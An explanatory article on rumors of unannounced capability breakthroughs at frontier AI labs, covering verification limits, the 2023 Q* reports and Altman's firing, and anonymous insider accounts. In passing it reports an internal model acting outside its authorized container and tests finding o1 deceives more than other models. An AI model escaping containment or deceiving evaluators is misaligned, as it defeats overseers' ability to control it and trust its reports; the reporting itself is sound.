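# Rumors of secret capability breakthroughs inside frontier AI labs

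## What outsiders can and cannot check about an AI lab

Frontier labs are the companies that train the most capable AI models, the best known being OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. People who work at these labs, or who know people there, sometimes say that a lab has an advance it has not announced, and often that the advance is dangerous. These rumors are usually about a capability breakthrough, which is a sudden gain in what a model can do or a major result that a model has produced. The rumors in November 2023 were about an OpenAI project called Q*, and those in November 2026 were about a result against lattice-based encryption, a family of methods meant to protect data from future quantum computers.

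A rumor is an unverified claim in circulation, whether true or false. A leak is information released without the lab's permission, and it may be accurate, partial or garbled. A claim is unverifiable if outsiders cannot confirm or refute it with the evidence available to them when it is made, so an unverifiable claim may also be true or false.

Many of the rumors concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that matches or surpasses people across most intellectual work. Definitions differ between labs. OpenAI's refers to economically valuable work. Google DeepMind researchers proposed a graded scale in 2023, on which a "competent" AGI outperforms half of skilled adults at a wide range of non-physical tasks and a "superhuman" one outperforms all of them. Two people with full access to the same model could therefore disagree about whether it is AGI, so a claim that a lab has AGI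 is harder to check than a claim that it has proved a particular theorem.

### Why labs have models that the public cannot use

A lab has a working model well before its customers do. *Under the Radar*, a 2026 America First Policy Institute paper that argues for more government access to unreleased models, describes how staff, after training ends, still have to make the model refuse harmful requests, build infrastructure that lowers the cost of running it, and improve it on important tasks. This takes weeks and can take much longer. OpenAI announced its reasoning model o3 in December 2024 and released it four months later. Before releasing GPT-4, it spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and revision.

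Other models never leave the lab. Anthropic told Axios in August 2026 that "exploratory versions" it never intends to release are part of its normal research. One researcher interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) expected labs to keep their largest models back because serving them is uneconomical and because rivals could distill them (train cheaper models on their outputs). The researcher expected labs to distill these models themselves and sell the smaller versions. A model that speeds up AI research is also worth more to its owner if competitors lack it. Of the 20 interviewees who clearly addressed whether labs would release models capable of AI research, half expected labs to keep them internal and a fifth expected public release.

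OpenAI slowed the release of its model Astra in the summer of 2026 because it could not rule out that the model had critical hacking capabilities. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that by November, many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely.

### Stronger unreleased models are a public fact

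The labs have confirmed that they hold better models than they sell, mostly by publishing what those models produced. An early case came in July 2025, when OpenAI announced that an experimental model had reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Engadget's *OpenAI's experimental model achieved gold at the International Math Olympiad* reported that the company did not expect to release anything that good at mathematics for several months.

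In 2026 it became routine for OpenAI to announce results from models it had not released. On August 1 it published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, a set of results found by an internal version of Astra on problems whose main question had seen no progress for at least a decade. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra about five weeks later, in the week Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) appeared, but by then it had a better model. That same week it announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. The solution came from an internal model "significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra", as quoted in Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). In October, Constantin's *OpenAI maths release* (2026) reported that OpenAI had put out 722 manuscripts from this stronger model, which was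 still unreleased.

Anthropic disclosed an internal model in its August 14 risk report. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that staff used the model heavily for coding and generating data, and that Anthropic did not plan to release it.

Outsiders can't say with much precision how wide the gap is between released and unreleased models. The America First Policy Institute put it at about two months in early 2026 and thought it was probably widening, because labs had begun to give selected partners access before the public. Mills's sources called the unreleased models "far more powerful" than the released ones, a description that doesn't quantify the gap. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi highlighted a test of how well a model can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, on which Model 2 scored 62.8% and Mythos 5 scored 50.3%.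 That is a real gain, though Anthropic judged the overall step smaller than the one that had produced the first Mythos model earlier in the year.

A rumor that a lab "has something better inside" therefore tells a listener almost nothing new. Whatever news it carries lies in the details.

### Four claims in one rumor

Rumors of secret breakthroughs usually combine four claims: a project exists, it has produced a certain result, the result is dangerous, and the lab is hiding it. Each claim depends on different evidence, and different people hold that evidence.

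| Claim | What would settle it | Who holds the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The project exists | A company statement, an internal document, or testimony from people who worked on it | The lab and many of its staff |
| It has produced the result | The result itself, such as a proof, working code, or performance on a test that outsiders set | The lab until it publishes, then anyone able to check |
| The result is dangerous | An analysis of what the result applies to and what it would cost to use | The lab and those it has briefed, then specialists at large |
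| The lab is hiding it | Records of who knew, when, and why the lab held back | The lab's management, and in part the people it told in confidence |

A lab can have a result for weeks before publishing it, as Anthropic did in the summer of 2026 with an attack on HAWK. HAWK is a digital signature scheme, a method of proving who sent a message. It was a candidate in a US government competition for post-quantum cryptography, meaning encryption and signatures designed to stay secure against large quantum computers. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that a researcher there and Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was not generally available, found a much better attack on HAWK in about 60 hours. Anthropic told HAWK's designers in June, gave advance copies to the US government and industry partners, and published on July 28.

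Someone briefed in June could have told a reporter that a secret Anthropic model had broken post-quantum cryptography and that the company was covering it up. The project and its result were real. Anthropic had code that recovered a key from start to finish, so a skeptic with the code could have run it to check the result.

The cryptographer Matthew Green reviewed the work once it was public, and his account suggests that the danger was limited (Green (2026), in *Some thoughts about Anthropic's new cryptanalysis results*). Nobody had deployed HAWK, and the attack did not carry over to Falcon, a related scheme on its way to becoming a standard. The demonstration worked against a deliberately weakened version that the designers had offered as a challenge. For that version, the expected number of steps needed to recover a key fell from 2<sup>64</sup> to 2<sup>38</sup>, a factor of about 67 million.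 The attack remained impractical against the larger keys. Doubling the key size would restore the security but sacrifice the efficiency that made HAWK attractive. Anthropic did keep the attack from the public for some weeks, but rather than covering it up, it had told the people who most needed to know, which is ordinary practice in computer security.

Results also differ in how easily anyone, including the lab, can verify them. Alongside the HAWK attack, Anthropic published a faster attack on 7 of the 10 rounds of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. The attack needs 2<sup>105</sup> chosen messages, so nobody can run it. Mythos Preview found it in a week, but two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. Anyone who leaked the result during that month would not yet have known whether it was correct.

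Outsiders can check an AI lab's mathematical results most easily. Many of OpenAI's proofs come with a version in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step, so a stranger can confirm the theorem without trusting OpenAI or seeing the model. The Lean file doesn't show how much human help the model had or how often it failed. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, noted in August that OpenAI had not said how many problems it had tried besides the ten it solved. For the October release, the company reported trying about 4,000 problems, which yielded 372 families of results. The week before, an advisory group of mathematicians had asked labs to publish the prompts, time and computing cost behind each result, and to stop testing hard problems on private models.

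Most of the evidence for general claims about a model's dangers, as opposed to claims about a single result, never becomes public. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed part of an Anthropic risk report from February 2026. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists what the reviewers could see and the public could not: five redacted passages, some internal monitoring results, and details of a staff survey. Elected officials can get less than these reviewers did. In a letter of September 2, 2026, the Office of Rep. Casar (2026) complained that Anthropic had not released logs of several cybersecurity incidents or said how many times in the past year an internal model had acted outside its authorized container, the closed environment meant to confine it.

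### How news gets out, and what holds it in

Many news stories rely on current staff who speak anonymously. Mills had more than two dozen sources "familiar with the internal debates", which could describe a researcher who has used the model or a colleague who has only heard others argue about it. Former staff have less to lose with their old employer, but their knowledge ends on the day they leave and is soon outdated because new models appear every few months.

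Outside experts whom a lab briefs in confidence, like HAWK's designers, may be the best judges of whether a result is real. The lab briefs only a few people and knows who they are, so it can easily trace a leak.

Documents also leak, when someone passes on a copy or leaves a file where others can find it. Their exact wording can matter. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department put export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The America First Policy Institute could see from a reportedly leaked text of the department's letter that it named those two models and no successors. Reports at the time suggested that a successor had just finished training.

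Executives and researchers volunteer hints about internal progress. Interviewees in *AI Researchers' Views* named "a culture of boasting about capabilities" as one of the reasons such progress becomes public, along with leaks and pressure to make money from it. After the olympiad result, OpenAI researcher Jerry Tworek said publicly that a "much better version" of the model would follow within months, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI promises a "much better version" of its Olympic math gold model*.

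Labs also hear rumors about each other and act on them. OpenAI began working on Navier–Stokes on September 1, 2026, after its researchers heard that someone had solved two of the Millennium Prize problems, famous math questions that each carry a $1 million award. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the rumor was that Anthropic's models had solved a major math problem, so accounts differed slightly even within the company. OpenAI still spent millions of dollars on computing in response to the rumor.

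Several things help keep a lab's unpublished work secret. Staff sign confidentiality agreements, which whistleblower law overrides only in some circumstances. Much of their pay is equity, so a leak that hurts the company also costs them money. Outsiders with advance knowledge usually accept an embargo, a promise to stay quiet until an agreed date. Anthropic and HAWK's designers coordinated theirs so that the news reached the competition's public mailing list on the day Anthropic published. Embargoes expire, so a rumor about embargoed work has a fair chance of being clearly confirmed or refuted within months, but confidentiality agreements often have no end date.

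### Why a false claim is hard to refute

To disprove a false rumor conclusively, a lab would have to open every training run, every version of every model and every internal conversation to outsiders, and those records also contain its trade secrets. Anthropic's August report, for example, covered events only up to July 15, so it could not rule out a rumor about the last week of July. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno et al., 2026) proposes that labs regularly disclose the capabilities, uses, safeguards and governance of their internal models, partly in public and partly in private reports to regulators. This would leave considerably less room for rumors, but it would still depend on each lab's own account of which models it has.

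A lab may be unsure of facts about its own systems. In the Navier–Stokes dispute, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster asked whether private material from his use of OpenAI's coding tool had played a part. OpenAI replied that it had not accessed his data in pursuing the proof, but "cannot rule out" that de-identified data from his usage had helped improve its models.

Capabilities are harder still to check, because a model may be able to do something that nobody has yet got it to do. In Anthropic's first attempts on AES, Claude kept concluding that there was nothing to find in such a well-studied cipher. The runs that led to the attack came only after the researcher sent it a few blunt messages telling it to look for hard and original ideas. If a journalist had asked during those first attempts whether the model could improve on the best attacks against AES, an honest employee would have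 said no. Anthropic also conceded in its August report that it was less confident than before in its assessment of Model 2, because its most concrete tests no longer registered gains in its models' abilities.

Searches by outsiders do not help much either. HAWK had survived two rounds of expert review over two years before Mythos Preview found an attack that, by Green's account, used no fundamentally new mathematics. If specialists can miss such a flaw for two years, failing to find a rumored flaw in a month is weak evidence that the lab has not found one. Outsiders can learn little about a stronger internal model by testing a lab's public ones, and some labs offer nothing to test. The America First Policy Institute gives the example of Safe Superintelligence, founded by OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, which has never released a model. According to the institute, the US government has no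 view into what the company has built.

A lab can quickly confirm a true claim by publishing a proof or working code. Outsiders can disprove a false claim only if it is specific, for instance if it includes a release date and nothing is released by then. "They have something big" includes no date or result to check, and a lab that denies it can't publish comparable evidence that it is false.

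## The Q* reports of November 2023

On November 16, 2023, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in San Francisco, Sam Altman said he had been "in the room" for four major discoveries at OpenAI, the latest within the previous couple of weeks. He did not say what it was. OpenAI's board fired him the next day.

A nonprofit controlled OpenAI, and the nonprofit's board could dismiss the chief executive without asking investors. Four directors backed the firing: Ilya Sutskever, also OpenAI's chief scientist; Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Adam D'Angelo, the head of Quora. In their announcement, they accused Altman of not being "consistently candid" with them but gave no examples. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, the company's main backer, and late on November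 21 the two sides agreed that Altman would return. D'Angelo was the only one of the four directors who kept a seat.

The directors had still not explained the firing when, on November 22, Reuters and The Information, a technology news site, published stories that seemed to explain it. They reported that OpenAI had made a breakthrough on a project called Q* (pronounced "Q-star") shortly before the firing. Whether the project was real, whether a letter about it caused the firing, and whether it posed a threat are again separate questions.

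### What the reporters had

*OpenAI researchers warned board of AI breakthrough ahead of CEO ouster* (Tong, Dastin and Hu, 2023), published by Reuters, relied on two anonymous sources. Both said that before the firing, several staff researchers had sent the board a letter warning of an AI discovery powerful enough to threaten humanity. Only one gave technical details, saying that some people at OpenAI thought Q* might be a breakthrough on the way to AGI. According to this source, the new model could solve certain mathematical problems when given a great deal of computing power. The problems were only at grade-school level, but the source said the results had made researchers very optimistic.

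Reuters acknowledged that its reporters had not seen the letter and could not verify what Q* could do, and that its sources had not specified which dangers the letter described. It also reported that the people who wrote the letter had not answered requests for comment, which suggests that the reporters knew whom to contact. The best-supported detail got little attention. In a longer version of the story, Reuters said that multiple sources had confirmed the existence of an "AI scientist" team at OpenAI. The team, formed by merging two older groups, Code Gen and Math Gen, was trying to improve models' reasoning so that they could eventually do scientific work.

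The Information's story covered the breakthrough itself, as The Decoder noted at the time, but apparently not the letter. It also described a milder worry. In a passage quoted by Platformer's *The OpenAI saga isn't over just yet*, some staff feared that OpenAI lacked "proper safeguards" for commercializing such advanced models. A company can lack safeguards for a product even if that product doesn't threaten anyone's survival. The two reports therefore support each other on the existence of Q*, but much less on its danger.

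The story lost some accuracy as others repeated it. Hetzner (2023) summarized it for Fortune the next morning in *OpenAI staff reportedly warned the board about an AI breakthrough*, and at one point wrote that the board had sent the letter rather than received it. Hetzner also suggested that Altman's summit remark may have referred to Q*, which is plausible, but Altman did not confirm it. A letter about Q* and encryption that looked forged also circulated.

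Meanwhile, attention turned to Sutskever. Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who usually ridicules fears of AI catastrophe, asked on X, "what did Ilya see?" Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs a competitor, replied that something had scared Sutskever enough to want Altman gone. Mollman (2023) reports the exchange in *Elon Musk warns ‘something scared’ OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever*. The exchange was based on the assumption that the board had acted out of fear of a discovery, which the Reuters story had only suggested.

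### How Reuters changed the wording

Reuters revised the story soon after publishing it. The first headline said a letter about an AI breakthrough had "precipitated" Altman's ouster. The later headline said only that researchers had warned the board "ahead of" the ouster, though the story's web address still contained the original verb. Other outlets carried copies of the text from different stages, so readers can compare the versions.

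The main changes concern Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer, who had briefly served as interim chief executive after the firing.

| | Earliest copy | Middle copy | Later copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role of the letter and Q* | "a catalyst that caused the board to oust Altman" | "a key development ahead of" the ouster | "key developments before" the ouster |
| What Murati told staff, according to one source | A letter about Q* "precipitated the board's actions" | Q* existed, and the board had received a letter before the firing | An internal message acknowledged Q* and a letter to the board |
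| OpenAI's response | Declined to comment | Murati had told staff what the media were about to report, without commenting on its accuracy | Substantially the same |
| Other reasons for the firing | The letter was one factor on a longer list of grievances | The same | The same, with an example: concern about commercializing advances before understanding the consequences |

The earliest Reuters copy already called the letter one factor among several. Reuters later removed the statement that the letter had caused the firing, along with Murati's supposed confirmation of it.

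Smaller edits also made the story less dramatic. Tong and colleagues had written that Altman hinted at the summit that "AGI was in sight", which Reuters later changed to "major advances". Reuters also replaced a loose definition of AGI, as AI smarter than humans, with OpenAI's own, which is about economically valuable work.

The change to Murati's part matters most for the evidence. If a senior executive had told staff that a letter about Q* led to the firing, that would have strongly supported the claim. But according to OpenAI's spokesperson, Reuters contacted the company about Q* and the letter, Murati warned staff that stories on those subjects were coming, and someone then told Reuters that Murati had acknowledged both. If that is right, Reuters may have taken a warning prompted by its own questions as confirmation. Murati could still have said more than the spokesperson admitted, and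 outsiders can't tell without seeing the message.

### Whether the board received a letter

A person familiar with the matter contradicted this almost immediately, telling The Verge that the board had never received a letter about such a breakthrough and that research progress had played no role in the firing, as 9to5Mac reported. Platformer then reported that the board had received no formal communication about Q*. On November 30 the news site The Messenger cited two people familiar with the board's thinking, who also said that no letter had arrived and that it was unclear whether anyone had ever written one, according to the extract in AllSides' *OpenAI Board Never Received Warning Letter About AI Breakthrough* (2023).

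People close to the directors were in a good position to know what the directors had received, and they had little obvious reason to hide such a letter. Most of the technology industry was calling the firing inexplicable, and a written warning from the company's own researchers would have given the board a respectable explanation. However, the three denials may all come from the same one or two people, so they are weaker evidence than denials from three separate witnesses would be.

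Both sides may have been honest. Researchers could have drafted a letter and never sent it, or told colleagues they had raised the matter with the board when they had only spoken to Sutskever. Reuters did not say whether its two sources had seen the letter.

Other documents may have caused confusion. Musk posted a link to an anonymous letter on the code-sharing site GitHub, supposedly from OpenAI staff, that accused Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, of deceit. Platformer reported that the board had never received that letter either. But before the firing, the three independent directors did receive a secret 52-page memo about Altman from Sutskever, who sent it as a disappearing email because he feared leaks. Someone who had heard only that a leading researcher had sent the board a confidential warning might well have connected it to Q*. This is a guess, but it would explain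 how Reuters found two people who believed in a letter that the board apparently never saw.

No copy of the Q* letter has surfaced since, although Musk's later lawsuit against OpenAI made many private messages and documents public. It now looks unlikely that the board received the letter, and it is still unclear whether anyone wrote one.

### Why grade-school mathematics excited researchers

Reuters explained the excitement by contrasting mathematics with ordinary writing. A language model produces text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next, and it may answer the same question differently on different tries. This variation does little harm in an email, but a mathematics problem usually has one right answer, and a single mistake can ruin the solution. If a model gets each step right 95% of the time, and errors are independent, it will finish a ten-step problem correctly only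 about 60% of the time. At 99% per step, the figure is about 90%. Researchers therefore wanted models that could notice a bad step, or make several attempts and recognize the best one.

OpenAI had worked on this in public for two years. Its 2021 paper *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* introduced GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 grade-school math problems, and a simple method for solving them. One model wrote many candidate solutions, and a second model, the verifier, estimated which was most likely to be correct. On GSM8K, adding a verifier helped about as much as making the main model thirty times larger. A lab could therefore get better answers by using more computing power to answer each question, without training a bigger model.

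*Let's Verify Step by Step*, which OpenAI published in May 2023 with Sutskever among its authors, went further. The usual way to train a verifier, outcome supervision, tells it only whether each solution reached the right final answer, so a solution with two errors that cancel out counts as good. The paper's alternative, process supervision, gives feedback on every step. People labeled about 800,000 steps in model-written solutions, and OpenAI used these labels to train a verifier that scores each step. When this verifier chose among many attempts at each problem, the system solved 78% of a sample from MATH, a collection of high-school competition problems, compared with about 72% for a verifier trained on final answers alone.

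By November 2023, OpenAI had already published results on mathematics well above grade-school level. GPT-4, which anyone could pay to use, had scored 92% on GSM8K in March, though OpenAI had included some of that dataset's practice problems in its training. Taken literally, the leak described a secret model with an ability GPT-4 already had.

The most likely explanation is that researchers were excited by how Q* solved the problems. It might have been a much smaller model than GPT-4, or it might have learned the skill with less human labeling. The source's phrase "given vast computing resources" suggests that the model might also have improved steadily as it got more computing power. Easy problems would then offer an early, low-compute test of a method that could later handle hard ones. Reuters' readers had no way to tell which of these was true, and some may have reasonably concluded that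 the story was overblown.

### What outsiders guessed from the name

With so little else to go on, many researchers started from the name. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards by trial and error, Q(s, a) is a standard symbol. It stands for the total reward a program can expect if it takes action *a* in situation *s*. Q-learning is a well-known method for estimating these values, and the star marks the best achievable ones. They satisfy the Bellman equation:

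Q*(s, a) = the expected value of [ r + γ · max Q*(s′, a′) ]

Here *r* is the immediate reward, s′ is the situation that follows, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available there. The number γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. A program that had the exact Q* function could act perfectly by always choosing the action with the highest value.

In mathematics, the situation can be the solution so far and the action can be the next line. If the only reward is 1 for a correct final answer, and γ is 1, then Q* is the probability of getting the problem right after writing that line and continuing as well as possible. A step-by-step verifier is meant to estimate something close to this, which is partly why the guess seemed natural.

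Others thought of A*, a search algorithm from the 1960s that finds the shortest route through a network. For each point *n*, it adds the distance travelled so far, g(n), to an estimate of the distance remaining, h(n), and it explores the point with the lowest total first. If the estimate never exceeds the true remaining distance, the first complete route that A* selects is the shortest. A combination of the two ideas would use a trained model to estimate how promising each partial solution is and a search procedure to decide which one to extend.

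Silas Alberti, speculating on X, compared this to AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the world's best Go players partly by searching a tree of possible moves. Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, listed several similar options and warned against excitement because academics had been exploring these ideas for months. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, had already said that the company's Gemini models would combine strengths of AlphaGo-type systems with language models. If the guesses were right, OpenAI might have been ahead on an approach that other labs were also pursuing.

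Some commentators went much further and concluded that OpenAI had probably solved planning, at least for small models. All of this was based on a two-character name and a few sentences from one anonymous person. OpenAI has not publicly explained what the name meant.

### From Q* to o1

Altman first responded publicly about a week after the reports, when The Verge asked him about Q* in an interview. He said that he had no particular comment on "that unfortunate leak". The Decoder took this as indirect confirmation, because Altman could easily have dismissed a made-up story. It is reasonable to infer that the project existed, but Altman didn't address the letter or the danger. Around the same time, two people familiar with the project told The Atlantic that OpenAI was working on Q* and had applied it to mathematics. They doubted that it was the kind of breakthrough that should cause existential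 dread. Altman again declined to discuss the project on Lex Fridman's podcast in March 2024, Futurism reported.

In July 2024, Reuters reported that OpenAI was developing a reasoning technology code-named Strawberry, previously called Q*. On September 12, OpenAI released o1-preview, which the press identified as Strawberry. It was the first of the company's reasoning models, which write out a long chain of intermediate steps before answering.

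These models fit the 2023 description quite well. OpenAI trained o1 with reinforcement learning and reported that it scored 83% on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest used in selecting the US olympiad team, against 13% for GPT-4o, the company's previous leading model. OpenAI also found that accuracy rose by roughly the same amount with each doubling of the computing power used to produce an answer. A researcher who had seen an early version of that trend in 2023, even on grade-school problems, would have had good reason to be optimistic.

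Guesses based on the name were also fairly accurate, since Q-learning is a form of reinforcement learning. OpenAI's public description of o1 does not confirm that A* or any similar search was involved.

The link between Q* and o1 still depends on anonymous sources. A code name can also cover a whole research program, so it would be too strong to say that the model from the leak was o1. But the reported succession of names, the focus on mathematics and the importance of computing power all suggest a connection. About ten months passed between the reports and a product that outsiders could test.

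### Why the board fired Altman

Later evidence about the board's motives suggests that Q* did not prompt the firing. After Altman's return, OpenAI's new directors had the law firm WilmerHale review the decision. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of the review, which attributed the firing to a breakdown in trust between the old board and Altman. WilmerHale found that the decision did not result from worries about product safety, security or the pace of development, which a frightening letter about Q* would have raised. Fortune (2024) reported that the firm also found that the board had acted within its discretion but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

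The review by itself is only moderately convincing. The board that ordered it had taken office as part of the deal for Altman's return, and OpenAI published the summary but not the underlying evidence. The company also had an interest in telling customers and investors that safety was not the problem.

Toner, who had no such interest, disputed in a long interview on the podcast *The TED AI Show* in May 2024 that a technological advance had frightened the board. *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (Hetzner, 2024) reports that she instead described years in which Altman had withheld information from the directors, misrepresented events and sometimes lied outright. The board had learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter. In October 2023 she had co-published a paper that compared OpenAI's approach to safety unfavorably with Anthropic's, and she said that Altman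 had then lied to other directors to try to push her off the board. The directors were already talking seriously about firing him. If Altman's summit remark referred to a discovery in early November, these discussions may well have started before it.

Musk's lawsuit, which accused OpenAI's leaders of abandoning the company's charitable mission, later put several of the people involved under oath. Sutskever, who in the popular version of the story had seen something terrifying, testified in a deposition on October 1, 2025 that he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year. He said he had been waiting until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam". On the first page of his memo, he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". The memo included sections on setting executives against one another and on retaliation for critical feedback from Murati.

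Under questioning, Sutskever admitted that much of this was secondhand. Murati had supplied most of the screenshots, and he had not checked several of the episodes with the people involved. He said he had since learned how important firsthand knowledge was. This weakens the memo as evidence about Altman's behavior, but it matters less for the question of Q*, because Sutskever was describing his own reasons for acting, even if the stories behind them were wrong.

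At the trial in Oakland in spring 2026, jurors heard from both Toner and McCauley (Fortune, 2026). Toner testified that Sutskever had started the process by raising serious concerns with her, and that a "pattern of behavior", not any single act, had led to the firing, according to live coverage by Robertson and Lopatto (2026). In a video deposition, McCauley described Altman's resistance to oversight, lies, and complaints from senior staff. "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us," she said (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). Murati testified that Altman had undermined her and had not always told the truth, and Sutskever again testified that his concerns dated from about a year before the firing, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*.

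KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* reports that the judge dismissed Musk's claims after an advisory jury sided with OpenAI. An earlier complaint by Musk had invoked Q*, but the ruling did not settle what it was. The testimony matters more than the verdict to the history of the rumor, because Toner, McCauley and Sutskever, who had voted to fire Altman, said under oath that they did so because of his conduct.

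AI safety had something to do with Altman's firing, though Murati said otherwise in the November 2023 interview with The Verge. Some of his alleged dishonesty was about safety procedures. Sutskever's memo covered a dispute over whether GPT-4 Turbo had to go before the Deployment Safety Board, which reviewed models before release. Slashdot's *Is the Altruistic OpenAI Gone?*, which summarizes an article in The Atlantic, reports that Altman had not been open with the directors about a breach of that board's rules. It also quotes Sutskever telling three of the directors that Altman should not have "the finger on the button for AGI".

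That is a fear about who would control a very powerful system in the future, and it can be explained without a discovery in November. As chief scientist, Sutskever presumably knew about the reasoning research without the letter, and the progress may have made Altman's conduct seem a more urgent problem to him. The known testimony doesn't establish that, and the reasons it describes are enough to explain the board's decision without Q*.

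### Whether Q* threatened humanity

The claim of danger was the most alarming in the Reuters story and the least detailed. The sources said the letter discussed AI's abilities and potential danger, but did not specify the danger. Reuters instead gave a general account of why some computer scientists fear highly intelligent machines.

Later events are strong evidence against any claim that the 2023 system was itself a threat to humanity. OpenAI sold access to o1, presumably a more capable successor, to ordinary ChatGPT subscribers. The company rated o1-preview a "medium" risk for helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that o1 deceived more consistently in controlled tests than other leading models. These findings were reasons for caution, but the risks they identified fell far short of a threat to humanity.

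The researchers might instead have meant that the *method* would eventually lead somewhere dangerous. Later events fit this claim better. In 2026 OpenAI delayed Astra because it could not rule out critical hacking abilities, and models that reason at length before answering have become far more capable than anyone could demonstrate in 2023. But such a warning is a forecast, and many people outside OpenAI were making similar ones without secret information. Without the letter's text, nobody can say which claim the researchers meant, if they wrote a letter at all.

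### How the claims stand in 2026

| Claim | Evidence for | Evidence against | Standing in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI had a project called Q* | Reuters and The Information; Altman's "unfortunate leak" remark; two people who spoke to The Atlantic | None of substance | True |
| It solved grade-school mathematics | One Reuters source; The Atlantic's sources on its use in mathematics | OpenAI published no results under that name | Very likely true, but GPT-4 could already solve most such problems |
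| It was an important advance in reasoning | The reported link to o1, and o1's results | Two people familiar with the project were skeptical in 2023 | Probably true; calling it a step to AGI depends on the definition |
| It became Strawberry and then o1 | Reuters in July 2024; similar methods and aims | OpenAI has not documented the succession | Probable |
| Researchers sent the board a letter about it | Two Reuters sources | Denials to The Verge, Platformer and The Messenger; no copy has surfaced | Unconfirmed, and receipt by the board is unlikely |
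| The letter caused the firing | The earliest Reuters wording, since changed | WilmerHale's review; testimony from Toner, McCauley and Sutskever | Almost certainly false |
| Q* threatened humanity | Secondhand descriptions of an unseen letter | OpenAI released o1 to the public without catastrophe | Unsupported for the 2023 system; as a forecast about the method, unresolved |

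## "AGI has been achieved internally": jokes, hints and anonymous accounts

On September 18, 2023, two months before the Q* reports, an anonymous X user called "Jimmy Apples" posted, "AGI has been achieved internally." Apples offered no evidence and didn't name a company, but had earlier hinted at working for OpenAI, so readers assumed the post was about OpenAI.

Few people outside a circle of AI enthusiasts paid attention until September 26, when Sam Altman repeated the sentence "AGI has been achieved internally" on r/singularity, a Reddit forum for speculation about runaway machine intelligence. Cuthbertson (2023) reported in *ChatGPT boss says he’s created human-level AI, then says he’s ‘just memeing’* that Altman then edited the comment to say it was a joke and that "when AGI is achieved it will not be announced with a Reddit comment". Will Depue, an OpenAI researcher, continued the joke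 with an AI-generated picture of the company's offices overflowing with paperclips, an allusion to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's story of an AI that destroys humanity to make as many paperclips as possible.

Outsiders could learn very little about OpenAI's research from the joke. If anything, it is slight evidence against the claim, because an executive hiding such a system would have had good reason not to draw attention to it. But the joke made the sentence famous. The Algorithmic Bridge noted in *AGI Has Been Achieved Internally* that most people hadn't believed Apples, whereas Altman's comment immediately provoked annoyance, worry and even ecstasy.

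Some followers also treated unrelated events as clues. Apples deleted the account that September, and The Spectator Australia's *Rishi Sunak is too late* (2023) described people wondering whether Apples had said too much and been fired. Apples was posting again by the end of October. Altman's comment was his first on Reddit in eight years, which seemed to add to the mystery.

### Judging an account by its predictions

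On September 28, Jorterder, a user of LessWrong, a forum where many members worry about AI risk, proposed investigating the rumor by checking Apples' earlier predictions (*Investigating the rumors of OpenAI achieving AGI*, 2023). The same day, Jorterder posted that Apples was "a credible insider". Other users voted the post down to a score of −6.

Apples' record looked good at first. On March 4, 2023, Apples correctly named March 14 as the release date of GPT-4. Apples also mentioned Arrakis and Gobi, both real code names for OpenAI models, and mentioned Gobi months before The Information reported on it. A photo of a receipt from a restaurant opposite OpenAI's headquarters was weaker evidence, since anyone can eat there.

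A commenter on Jorterder's post was not convinced, and compared Apples's correct predictions to a trick that sports fans play on Twitter, presumably posting many predictions and deleting the wrong ones after the match. Apples deleted old posts every few months, so much of the record survived only in other people's retellings, and nobody could count the wrong predictions. One supposed success was a claim that GPT-5 had finished training in October 2022 with 125 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Nobody had confirmed this, and Altman had said publicly in April 2023 that OpenAI was not yet training GPT-5.

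An account can build an impressive record by luck even if it deletes none of its predictions. Suppose 30 accounts each pick a random day in a 30-day window for a product launch. Each has a 1 in 30 chance of being right, but the chance that at least one is right is 1 − (29/30)<sup>30</sup>, or about 64%. Afterwards people quote the account that was right and forget the rest. According to The Spectator Australia, other people had guessed the GPT-4 date and got it wrong.

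Hardly anyone would guess the code names "Gobi" and "Arrakis" by luck, though, so Apples probably had some contact with people who knew OpenAI's plans. But engineers, marketing staff, business partners and journalists under embargo may all know a launch date or a code name, and most of them don't know how well an experimental model performs. Someone can also know a project's name without knowing whether it worked. In October 2023 The Information reported that OpenAI had dropped Arrakis because it didn't run as efficiently as the company had hoped.

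The method therefore supports only the conclusion that Apples sometimes had access to product news. Testing Apples on research would require a complete set of dated claims about research results, saved before anyone knew the outcomes, and the deletions make that impossible. The closest comparison is probably Apples' April 2023 forecast that AGI would arrive by 2025, and people still disagree about whether it came true.

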